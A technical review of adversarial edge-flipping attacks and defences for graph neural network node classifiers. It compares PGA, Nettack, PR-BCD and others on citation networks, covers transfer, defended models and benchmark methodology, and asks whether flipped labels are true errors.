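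Real attacks meet none of these conditions fully, and none of the global attacks here is guaranteed to come close to the best possible result. A classic theorem guarantees that greedy choice reaches at least 63% of the best possible total if adding an item never reduces the total and an item's contribution never increases as the set grows. The number of flipped labels breaks the theorem's second condition because, when a node needs two edges to flip, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes a whole flip. A smooth attack loss may not meet the theorem's conditions either, since pairs of edges can reinforce or cancel each other.

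Geisler and colleagues say that their attacks give only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under the worst possible attack. The same is true of PGA. It reduces the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 66.26% with 263 flips, but a better search might find 263 flips that reduce it considerably further.

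## Do the same targets and edges work on other and defended models?

PGA takes only the node degrees from the graph, and these stay the same whatever model the victim uses. Its margins, predicted classes and edge gradients come from a surrogate that the attacker has trained, so a node that is weak on the surrogate may be robust on the victim model. Suppose node A has two neighbours and a margin of 0.3 on the surrogate but 0.8 on the victim model. The attacker expects one fake edge to be enough, because $0.3\times3 = 0.9$. On the victim model, $0.8\times3 = 2.4$, so the label flips only after the third edge, and an attacker who adds one edge and moves on has wasted it. The anchor may also be a poor choice, since the second most likely class can differ between the two models.

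### Changing the surrogate

Zhu and colleagues tested PGA with two surrogates, a GCN and the linear SGC. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five undefended victim models on Cora. One of them, GAT, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. "Best other attack" is the strongest of the seven attacks Zhu and colleagues compared with PGA.

| Victim | No attack | Best other attack | PGA, GCN surrogate | PGA, SGC surrogate |
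|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.02 | 68.90 | 66.26 | 72.52 |
| GAT | 83.12 | 72.02 | 71.22 | 73.52 |
| SGC | 80.74 | 68.68 | 67.50 | 66.64 |
| GraphSAGE | 81.52 | 72.12 | 71.42 | 73.14 |
| APPNP | 83.92 | 75.14 | 74.60 | 76.86 |

Against a GCN, switching to the linear surrogate, SGC, weakens PGA by 6.3 points. This drop is larger than both PGA's lead over the next best attack (2.6 points) and the gain from choosing targets with its filters instead of at random (3.7 points). PGA would then rank behind GR-BCD, PR-BCD and PGD with the tanh margin.

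The SGC surrogate did better than the GCN surrogate only when the victim was also an SGC, by 0.9 points on Cora, 2.4 on Cora-ML and 3.9 on Pubmed, though not on Citeseer. Zhu and colleagues point out that such an attacker in effect knows the victim's architecture. The GCN surrogate was better in the other 37 of their 40 combinations of network and victim, including all those with defended victims. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that most of the victims have nonlinear layers, which SGC leaves out.

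The PGA paper describes the method with the formula for a linear surrogate, but its main results match the rows for the GCN surrogate. Someone who reproduced PGA from the formula would probably get the weaker attack.

Other attacks are also weaker on models other than the one they were computed on. Wang, Pang and Dong computed four certificate-weighted attacks on a GCN and applied them to an SGC, whose accuracy under the same attacks was 2 to 3 points higher than the GCN's. The two models are very similar, so this is an easy test of transfer. Ngo and colleagues ran a harder test, giving PR-BCD a GCN surrogate and trying it on several victims. It beat Nettack at all five budgets on Cora and Citeseer when the victim was a GCN, but it did not beat even the simple gradient attack FGA against GraphSAGE and two models that combine neighbours in other ways. A comparison of attacks on GCN victims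 alone therefore favours those with a GCN surrogate.

Mafi and colleagues analysed which parts of an attack that changes features instead of edges should transfer. They split the attack into one factor that depends only on node degrees and another that depends on the source GCN's weights. The degree factor is the same for every architecture, while the weight factor helps only if other models learn similar weights. On Cora-ML, the attack lowered the accuracy of other models by 56.0 to 58.3 points, compared with 57.4 for the source GCN. On networks with binary features, where the models' weights differed more, it kept only 21% to 69% of its effect.

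Similarly, PGA's margin filter needs a surrogate and its degree filter doesn't. Zhu and colleagues' filter experiment doesn't clearly show that the degree filter transfers better as a result. Averaged over the four networks, using only the degree filter lowered accuracy more than using only the margin filter, by 0.9 points on the GCN, 1.6 on GAT, 1.3 on SGC, 0.5 on GraphSAGE and 0.6 on APPNP. Compared with the GCN, the degree filter's advantage was larger on two of the unfamiliar models and smaller on the other two. The edges came from the surrogate in every case, which may hide a difference between the filters.

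### Changing the victim

PGA, using its GCN surrogate, was the strongest attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of undefended model and network. The exception was the near tie with GR-BCD on the Pubmed GCN. But PGA's leads were often small. On Cora, it led by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the four models other than the GCN, which is comparable to the variation between runs.

PGA also did less damage to those models. It lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 15.8 points, but APPNP's by only 9.3. This could mean that the edges transferred badly, or that APPNP is harder to attack whatever the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. Their attack, MiBTack, uses the victim's own gradients and so doesn't depend on transfer, but it still needed more edges per target on APPNP than on a GCN. The averages were 2.0 and 1.3 on Cora, and 22.0 and 7.8 on Polblogs. They suggest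 that APPNP relies less on edges because it preserves more of each node's own features.

A node's robustness therefore depends partly on the model, and an attacker limited to one edge per target will fail more often on APPNP, even with perfect knowledge of it.

### Models with defences

Zhu and colleagues also attacked five models designed to resist changes to the graph. The Jaccard defence removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. MedianGCN replaces the GCN's weighted mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of a single extreme neighbour. GNNGuard gives dissimilar neighbours less weight in each layer, and carries over part of the weighting from the previous layer to keep it stable. RGCN represents features as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain ones. GRAND trains on many copies of the features with random parts set to zero.

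A defence that replaces the mean with the median can change which nodes are weak. Suppose a target and its four neighbours each have a score of 0.1, and the attacker adds fake neighbours with a score of −1. One fake neighbour makes the mean negative, but the median stays at 0.1 until the attacker adds a fifth. The node's robustness is therefore 1 under the mean and 5 under the median. The median helps much less if the real neighbours already disagree, because a few fake ones can then change the majority.

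The next table shows PGA's lead over the best other attack, in percentage points of accuracy. A negative number means another attack did more damage.

| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| RGCN | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Jaccard | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| MedianGCN | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| GRAND | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
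| GNNGuard | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −3.7 |

PGA keeps its lead on RGCN, but RGCN offers little protection. Its accuracy on Cora after the attack was 68.08%, less than 2 points above the undefended GCN's. On the three models that held up best on Cora (MedianGCN, GRAND and GNNGuard), PGA's lead mostly disappears. GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora was 76.08% after PGA and 80.46% after random edge changes, a gap of only 4.4 points, which left little room for the attacks to differ.

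On Pubmed, GNNGuard protected less, and PGA was clearly weaker than PR-BCD. PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 52.36%, GR-BCD to 55.80% and PGA to 56.08%, though PGA's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The difference grew when Zhu and colleagues retrained GNNGuard on the attacked graphs, where accuracy was 53.48% under PR-BCD and 61.10% under PGA. The full greedy baseline also did more damage than PGA in that test, reducing accuracy to 59.44%. A plausible cause is that greedy attacks tend to pick the anchors with the most extreme effect on a GCN, which are often very unlike the target, and GNNGuard reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes.

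Other studies broadly agree on which defences help. In one test on Cora in *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020), an indirect attack reduced a GNN's accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. Accuracy under attack was 52.0% with the Jaccard defence and 66.5% with GNNGuard. *GUARD* (2022), which proposes a defence based on anchor nodes, found that most earlier defences gave little or no protection against targeted attacks, but that median-based models and GNNGuard did better. GNNGuard was also the most effective defence on the citation networks in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. However, it relies on neighbours being similar, and it removed every edge from Chameleon, a network where neighbours mostly belong to different classes.

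### When the attacker knows about the defence

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker chose edges using an ordinary surrogate model and ignored the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks that ignored the defence and attacks that accounted for it. When they transferred attacks from an undefended GCN to a model with the Jaccard defence, accuracy on the target nodes in Cora rose from 0 to about 0.7. When the attack accounted for the defence, accuracy fell close to 0 again, and the attack needed only slightly more edges.

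The small increase in edges suggests that the defence mainly changed which edges worked and did little to make the nodes more robust. The same targets were still easy to flip through different anchors. A minimum-budget attack is especially sensitive to this kind of defence when transferred to a defended model, because it has no spare edges. If a target needs two fake edges and the defence removes one, the target keeps its label.

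*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) surveyed 49 papers that proposed robust GNNs and found that almost none had tested against an attacker who takes the defence into account. It then designed such attacks for seven defences. All seven were less robust than reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN.

A defence can still give some protection when the attacker knows how it works. Geisler and colleagues attacked their own median-based model with full knowledge of its design. The model, which also spreads each node's connections over a wider neighbourhood, kept much higher accuracy than an ordinary GCN at every budget above 1% of edges. Greedy attacks did worse than PGD and PR-BCD on this model. PGA is also greedy, so it might not regain its lead even with knowledge of the defence.

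### Defending with the attacker's estimates

Defenders can use the same estimates of weakness as attackers, for example in adversarial training, where they attack the graph and then retrain the model on the result. Wang, Pang and Dong did this on Cora with their certificate-weighted attacks. Against the version with the Carlini-Wagner loss, retraining raised accuracy under attack from 73% to 76% but lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 84% to 73%.

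The defender gains 3 points if an attack happens and loses 11 if it doesn't, so average accuracy improves only if the chance of an attack is above $11/14$, or about 79%. For the cross-entropy version, which gains 2 points and loses 12, the threshold is 86%. Wang, Pang and Dong didn't repeat the training with unweighted attacks, so it is unclear whether the certificates helped the defender.

Purification instead removes suspicious edges before the model uses the graph. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* presents a method called ProGAP, which first trains an edge detector on another graph where it knows which edges the attack added. The detector combines the similarity of the two nodes' features with information about the surrounding structure. To adapt it to a new graph, ProGAP looks for vulnerable nodes. A node counts as low-degree if

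$$d_v < \mu_d - H\sigma_d$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees, and $H$ is the average feature similarity of joined nodes. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and $H = 0.2$, the cut-off is 3, which selects nodes with one or two edges. With $H = 0.8$ it would be 0 and select none. A matching rule finds nodes that are unusually dissimilar to their neighbours.

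ProGAP then adds a learned vector, called a prompt, to the features of nodes whose neighbours are mostly vulnerable. A low-degree node joined only to well-connected nodes therefore gets no degree prompt, even if it is easy to flip. The prompts change how the detector scores the edges, while its parameters stay fixed.

After an attack changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, accuracy was 78.6% with ProGAP and 60.0% for a GCN without it. On the clean graph, ProGAP lowered accuracy by about 2 points, from 83.9% to 82.0%. It took about 4 seconds to run on Cora and 10 on Pubmed. Under an evasion attack with full knowledge of each defence, ProGAP kept 71.5% accuracy on Cora, while the GCN kept 59.0% and GNNGuard 61.5%. These figures come from one type of adaptive attack, and a stronger one might do more damage.

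Most of ProGAP's protection comes from the edge detector. In eight tests on four networks, removing the detector's structural part lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 points. Removing the prompt for low similarity lowered it by an average of 3.0 points, and removing the one for low degree lowered it by 1.7. Similarity to neighbours, which Zhu and colleagues left out of their comparison of node properties, was therefore more useful than degree for this defence.

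### Protecting parts of the graph in advance

A defender may also be able to prevent changes to selected parts of the graph. In *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing pairs of nodes and preventing an attacker from adding or removing an edge between them. The model and the clean graph stay the same, so accuracy without an attack doesn't change. They compute each node's worst-case margin, the lowest that any allowed attack can produce, and use gradients to find the pairs whose protection most increases the sum of these margins. Protecting 5% of edges increased the number of provably robust nodes by 12%, 42% and 65% in three networks.

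Fixed pairs offer no protection against an attacker who adds new nodes. Tao, Cao and colleagues therefore extended the idea to whole nodes in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (2023). No one can add or remove a protected node's edges. The method estimates how much protecting each candidate would raise the total worst-case margin, protects the best one, and repeats. With 5% of nodes protected, the number of provably robust nodes rose by 79%, 100% and 294% in the three networks. On Cora-ML, protecting 28 nodes made 420 nodes robust.

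Protecting nodes also helped against an actual attack. When Meta-Self changed 20% of Cora-ML's edges, accuracy was 70.3% without a defence, 76.1% with 5% of nodes protected and 76.7% with GNNGuard. Protecting 5% of node pairs raised accuracy only to 70.4%. By the paper's count, that was nearly 400,000 pairs, about fifty times the number of edges in the network.

The protected nodes tend to be well-connected nodes on many shortest paths, not weak ones, and only about a quarter of them share a class with their neighbours. This may be partly because the certificates assume an attack that can change at most d − 6 edges at a node with d edges. Nodes with six or fewer edges are therefore safe from direct changes, and an attack can reach them only through better-connected nodes. The increases in provably robust nodes are thus little evidence of protection against the direct single-edge attacks that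 flip the predictions for most nodes in Cora.

Immunization also has practical drawbacks. The certificates work only for models like PPNP (the exact version of APPNP), and the computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes. The defender must also control the graph well enough to block changes. In a social or payment network, blocking new edges at the best-connected accounts would also stop genuine connections, and experiments on fixed graphs can't measure that harm. Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences give priority to low-degree nodes, but a small protection budget can't cover them all, since 5% of Cora is only 135 nodes.

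## Do the reported gains hold under stricter evaluation?

An attack's success rate is an average over the nodes its designers chose to test. Nodes vary so much in robustness that testing different ones can change this average by more than the difference between two attacks' success rates.

### Nettack's forty targets

The most widely copied way to choose targets is Nettack's, which takes ten nodes with large classification margins, ten with small margins and twenty at random, all from nodes that the attacker's surrogate model labels correctly. Zügner and colleagues chose new targets for each of five random splits of the nodes into training, validation and test sets.

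A quarter of these targets are the correctly labelled nodes closest to the decision boundary, which almost any attack can flip. The ten targets with the largest margins only partly offset them, because a confident prediction can depend on just two neighbours, as node B's does in the earlier example. No targets were chosen for their high degree.

The generous budget of degree plus two also helps the attack. With that many flips, adding edges to random nodes of other classes left only 61% of targets correctly labelled in Cora and 36% in Polblogs. Nettack did far better on both networks, but any edges to nodes of other classes would have achieved part of its success.

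The surrogate had labelled all of the targets correctly, but a GCN trained on the unaltered Cora graph misclassified 10% of them. A poisoning test that counts every misclassified target as a success therefore includes errors that would have occurred without an attack.

According to Ngo and colleagues, the experiments on PR-BCD and GOttack selected targets the way Nettack did, and those on SGA used random targets. Neither method tests well-connected nodes as a separate group.

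### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on six networks under the same rules. They ran 453,461 experiments, including 354,501 to choose model settings. Earlier studies often attacked a model with fixed settings, but this study chose each victim and surrogate model as the best of many candidates on clean validation data. For a GCN victim, it compared 2,187 candidates on each split.

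For most networks, the evaluation used five splits and three runs per split, with 50 correctly labelled targets in each run. These were the ten nodes with the highest degrees, the ten with the lowest degrees, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest margins, and ten random nodes. Each percentage for these networks is an average over 750 attacks.

The next table gives the share of Cora targets misclassified after an evasion attack with a budget of one edge. The first column of results covers targets chosen without regard to degree. Its values come from adding the published differences back to the benchmark's main results.

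| Attack | GCN, degree ignored (%) | GCN, full mix (%) | GNNGuard, full mix (%) | Seconds for 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 43.00 | 32.13 | 8.13 | 159 |
| Nettack | 36.75 | 29.60 | 6.80 | 20 |
| PGD | 41.00 | 29.33 | 6.80 | 111 |
| GOttack | 39.50 | 28.53 | 8.40 | 8 |
| FGA | 39.75 | 27.87 | 6.67 | 0.4 |
| SGA | 36.25 | 26.27 | 8.40 | 17 |
| Simple baseline | 16.50 | 13.20 | 6.27 | 0.2 |

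PR-BCD leads Nettack on the GCN by 19 of the 750 attacks, which is less than the standard deviation between runs for either method. The ranking also depends on the mix of targets, and Nettack rises from fifth to second when the degree groups are included.

Ngo and colleagues report an average fall of 9.8% from adding degree to the target selection. This is a difference between two rates, so the unit is percentage points. The average covers all attacks, budgets and undefended models on three citation networks, with average falls of 6.9 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on Pubmed. PR-BCD's fall of 10.87 points in the table is a quarter of its original rate.

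The benchmark attributes the fall to high-degree nodes, but they can't explain all of it. On Pubmed, FGA's one-edge success rate against a GCN fell from 57% to 36%. If the original targets were forty nodes in Nettack's mix, adding ten high-degree nodes would lower the rate only to 46%, even if none of them flipped. The new mix also replaces ten random nodes with the ten lowest-degree ones, which should raise the rate if low-degree nodes are easier to flip. Either the low-degree nodes flipped less often than random ones, or the two sets of targets differed in some other way.

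The earlier rate of nearly 90% for Cora nodes with one neighbour doesn't resolve this. It probably includes larger budgets, since it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with an overall rate of about 30%.

Tuning the victim model also changed an attack's misclassification rate, by an average of 5.2 points up or down. In poisoning attacks on GIN, a GNN designed to distinguish different neighbourhoods as sharply as possible, SGA did 15 points better on average against tuned models than against fixed ones on Cora and Citeseer. The baseline did about 9 points worse against tuned versions of GIN and GraphSAGE. Testing on an untuned victim can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

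### How good is the simple baseline?

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses neither gradients nor a surrogate model. For each flip, it chooses at random between adding and removing an edge. To add one, it samples non-neighbours of the target and connects the target to the sampled node with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples existing neighbours and cuts the edge to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values.

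This strategy works poorly against a GCN, which gives high-degree anchors little weight. About half of its edge flips are removals, which rarely change a label, and its additions ignore the anchor's class. With five edges, it changed the labels of 32% of Cora's targets, while Nettack, FGA, PGD, SGA and GOttack each changed between 59% and 65%. The more elaborate attacks clearly outperform it on an undefended GCN.

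On defended models, however, the baseline had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings, and Ngo and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on the progress claimed for newer attacks. Some of these wins mean little. Against GNNGuard on Cora, for example, all seven attacks were within about 2 points of each other, which is less than the variation between runs. The result for GRAND is more convincing, since the baseline won 26 of 30 comparisons across the three citation networks. But the other attacks chose their edges without knowing about the defence, so the comparison shows how well they transfer to GRAND, not how well they could do if they took it into account.

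The attacks differ more clearly in running time than in success rate. On Pubmed, with one edge per target, SGA took 18 seconds to run 50 attacks, Nettack 7 minutes and PGD 69 minutes. On Arxiv, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished the evaluation within the 120-hour limit. With one edge per target, SGA flipped 37% of the GCN's targets on Arxiv, compared with 23% for PR-BCD and 16% for the baseline, although PR-BCD was the strongest one-edge attack against the GCN on the smaller Cora network.

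### Why 30% and not 80%?

The one-edge rates in the benchmark are far below the 80% that Chen and colleagues found by exhaustive search on Cora. The mix of targets explains only part of the difference. Excluding the degree groups, PR-BCD flipped 43% of targets, or about 17 out of 40. If these included all ten nodes with the smallest margins and none of the ten with the largest, then about seven of the 20 random nodes flipped, or 36%. The exhaustive search covered every node and flipped more than twice that share.

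The two studies also count success differently. The exhaustive search counted any changed prediction, even if the original was wrong, while the benchmark attacked only nodes that the model had labelled correctly. This can't matter much, because if the GCN labelled 82% of nodes correctly, the search flipped at least 75% of those, even if it also flipped every wrong prediction.

Most of the remaining difference must come from the victim models or from the attacks, which used a surrogate model to choose edges instead of testing every edge on the victim.

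Some evidence suggests that access to the victim model helps. Using the victim's gradients, MiBTack needed only 330 edges for 250 Cora targets. If every target needed at least one edge, at least 170 of them (68%) needed exactly one.

But direct access to the defended model doesn't always make an attack stronger. Ngo and colleagues also ran a version of PR-BCD directly on the defended model RGCN, where it flipped 28% of Cora's targets with one edge. It flipped 32% when it chose edges using an ordinary GCN as a surrogate, so PR-BCD's search can miss the best edge even when it runs on the model under attack.

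The victim models also differed, because Ngo and colleagues tuned theirs. Running the exhaustive search on the benchmark's own targets and victim models would distinguish between these explanations. On Cora, this would take about 135,000 runs of each trained model, or a little over two minutes at a millisecond per run.

### Networks where neighbours usually differ in class

Most results on vulnerable targets come from citation networks, where neighbours tend to share a class. The benchmark also includes Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of Wikipedia pages where they usually don't. These are the one-edge evasion rates for a GCN, in per cent:

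| Attack | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 69.87 | 58.00 |
| FGA | 62.40 | 62.40 |
| SGA | 52.00 | 45.47 |
| PGD | 47.73 | 44.00 |
| Simple baseline | 24.93 | 21.87 |
| GOttack | 13.33 | 23.47 |
| Nettack | 1.87 | 3.07 |

Nettack had the best average rank on the citation networks, but here it almost never succeeded. A ranking from Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed is weak evidence of how attacks rank on other kinds of network.

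The high rates on Squirrel are also surprising because its nodes have 83 edges on average. In the averaging model from the four-node example, one fake edge flips a node with 83 neighbours only if its margin is below about 0.012. Many predictions on Squirrel may have margins that small, since neighbours so often belong to different classes. The tuning could also have contributed, because it allowed the GCN to take the maximum over neighbours instead of a weighted sum. Under a maximum, one extreme neighbour can determine a feature however many others there are. The baseline's standard deviation on Squirrel was 33 points, larger than its mean, so some runs were far easier to attack than others. This would be consistent with a victim model whose best settings changed from split to split.

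Defences also change the results. RUNG, which reduces the weight of edges between nodes with very different features, kept every one-edge evasion rate on these two networks below 3%. GNNGuard removed every edge in Chameleon, which brought its misclassification rate to zero and would look like perfect robustness to someone who didn't check the graph.

PGA has not been tested this way. Zhu and colleagues evaluated it on four citation networks. PGA looks for anchors in each target's second most likely class. If most of a node's real neighbours already belong to other classes, adding another neighbour from a different class may not change its predicted label as intended.

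### Checking PGA's results by arithmetic

The benchmark covers targeted attacks, so it doesn't include PGA either. But the earlier comparison for Cora, between the labels PGA's budget could flip and the correct predictions it removed, extends to all four networks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

This requires the size of the test set, which the paper doesn't state. The rounding of the accuracies points to 1,000 nodes, as explained earlier, and the number of targets is consistent with that. Cora's 276 targets are 28% of 1,000. If degree and margin were unrelated, a filtering ratio of about 0.53 would keep that share, which is within the range of 0.45 to 0.85 used in the published tests. If PGA had selected from all of Cora's roughly 2,500 unlabelled nodes, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 0.33, below that range. A test set of 1,000 is therefore likely but not certain, and the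 figures below assume it.

| Network | Budget | Labels within reach | Correct predictions lost | Lost as share of reachable | GCN's error before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 263 | 246 | 158 | 64% | 18% |
| Citeseer | 227 | 213 | 103 | 49% | 29% |
| Cora-ML | 407 or 815 | 313 | 203 | 65% | 17% |
| Pubmed | 2,216 | 618 to 692 | 492 | 71% to 80% | 21% |

The budget for Cora-ML is uncertain because the paper lists 16,316 edges for 2,995 nodes. Zügner and colleagues counted only 7,981 edges in the network's largest connected part, which has 2,810 of those nodes, so the larger figure probably counts every edge twice. If the 5% budget was also based on that figure, the attack could change about 10% of the real edges. Either budget was enough to flip all 313 nodes that needed one or two edge changes.

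On Cora, nodes that the GCN had already misclassified could account for the whole shortfall of 88 predictions. Suppose a share $a$ of the 246 flipped nodes had correct labels before the attack, and half of the wrong ones became correct. The net loss is then

$$246\left(a - \frac{1-a}{2}\right)$$

This equals 158 when $a$ is about 0.76. That value is believable, because the GCN's overall accuracy on Cora was 82% and its accuracy should be somewhat lower on nodes with few edges and modest margins. Citeseer, the network with the highest error rate before the attack, also has the largest shortfall, as it should if this explanation is right.

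PGA may therefore flip nearly as many labels as its budget allows. But the same figures are also consistent with an attack that flips fewer nodes, a larger share of which were correctly labelled, and wastes some edges because they transfer poorly or are duplicated within a greedy step. Reporting the number of changed predictions alongside the accuracy would distinguish the two cases.

The 246 provides a common scale for the attacks, though it isn't a strict upper limit, since a single edge between two weak nodes can flip both. On Cora, PGA used 1.7 edges for each correct prediction it removed, GR-BCD used 2.0, and PGA with random targets used 2.2.

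A bigger concern is that PGA's lead over GR-BCD on Cora, which is 2.6 points or 26 nodes out of 1,000, might not hold on other test nodes. PGA's standard deviations are small, but they probably describe five runs on the same split, so they would reflect random variation in training and in the attacks but not the choice of training and test nodes. SGC's accuracy on the clean Pubmed graph was 77.40% with a standard deviation of 0.00, which would be very unlikely if the test nodes had changed between runs. Ngo and colleagues did vary the training and test nodes, using five splits.

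The victim models also used a library's default settings instead of tuned ones. PGA might well keep its lead under a stricter procedure, but the published experiments don't test this.

The poisoning results don't provide independent confirmation either. They reuse the graphs from the evasion attack, so any lucky choice of edges carries over. The benchmark also retrains its victim models on the same altered graphs, a reasonable way to test whether an attack survives retraining. But the poisoning comparison for PGA included only attacks designed for evasion or versions without retraining. It left out purpose-built poisoning attacks such as GraD, so it doesn't show that PGA is the best poisoning attack.

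### Does a flipped label always mean an error?

All these tests count an attack as successful if the model's new label differs from the node's original class. This assumes that the attack leaves the true class unchanged. A person can check that a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can inspect a graph in the same way. If an attack adds three edges to a node with two neighbours, most of the evidence about the node's class now comes from the attack.

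*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* tests the assumption on the synthetic graphs mentioned earlier. Each node belongs to one of two classes and has features drawn around its class's average. The edge probabilities are chosen to match Cora. They are 0.63% between nodes of the same class and 0.15% between nodes of different classes, so a node has about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other. Because the rules that generate the graph are known, Bayes' rule gives a node's most likely class from its features and edges.

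In this model, each neighbour is roughly one vote. A neighbour from class one raises the log-odds of class one by

$$\log\frac{0.0063}{0.0015} \approx 1.4$$

and a neighbour from class two lowers them by the same amount. If the features say nothing, the most likely class is simply the majority among the neighbours. If the averages of the two classes are $K$ standard deviations apart, the features add $K^2/2$ on average in favour of the true class. That is worth less than one neighbour when $K$ is 1.5, about three when $K$ is 3, and nearly nine when $K$ is 5.

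The experiment connected each test node to nodes of the other class and recomputed its most likely class. The last three columns give the percentage of test nodes whose most likely class changed.

| $K$ | Accuracy from features alone (%) | One edge | Three edges | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 14.3 | 58.5 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 6.8 | 38.2 | 92.9 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
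| 5.0 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

The objection is therefore serious for Nettack's budget of the target's degree plus two, unless the features almost determine the class. It is much weaker for a single edge. In synthetic graphs with two classes, one edge changed the most likely class of only 14% of nodes even when the features were useless, whereas one edge could flip 80% of predictions in Cora. These synthetic graphs are only a rough guide to Cora, but the difference is large.

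This concern is harder to dismiss for an attack that selects weak targets. If a node has one real neighbour and one fake neighbour from the other class, its neighbours are evenly split and only its features can indicate its class. PGA chooses nodes with few edges and modest margins, which also tend to be nodes whose most likely class is easy to change. The share of its targets whose most likely class changes could be well above the average for all nodes, but the synthetic experiment doesn't measure it.

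The same work counts a flip as truly adversarial only if the model was right before the attack and the attack changes the model's prediction without changing the most likely class. Many flips within the usual budgets still meet this definition. Ranking models by this stricter measure gave the same order as the conventional one when the attack was strong, but the order could change considerably when it was weak.

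It also identifies the opposite fault, which it calls over-robustness, where a model keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. With a budget equal to the node's degree and $K = 0.5$, over-robustness made up 30% of a GCN's measured robustness against a weak attack and 11% against Nettack. A defence that makes a model ignore its edges would therefore score well on a conventional robustness test for the wrong reason. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the share under the weak attack from 30% to 21% without lowering accuracy.

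A GCN can both underreact and overreact to added edges on the same network. In Cora-ML, the experiment connected each target to anchor nodes from one other class, chosen for having the most similar features. The median node with one real neighbour kept its label after more than ten such edges. In the synthetic model, all anchors from the other class count equally as evidence, whatever their features. The GCN instead seems to underreact to ordinary neighbours and overreact to a few extreme ones, which are the anchors that a good attack finds.

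Whether a flipped prediction is an error also depends on what the label means. A paper's subject doesn't change when someone adds a false citation, and a fraudster with fake links to reliable customers is still a fraudster. Bayes' rule gives a different answer in the synthetic model because it treats the fake edges as natural products of the network. If the label describes a fact for which the edges are only evidence, the flipped prediction is a real error and harms whoever relies on it. It may still not be a flaw in the model, since no classifier could be expected to do better given only the altered graph and no way to identify the fake edges. The owner would then need other information, such as when each edge appeared or which account created it.
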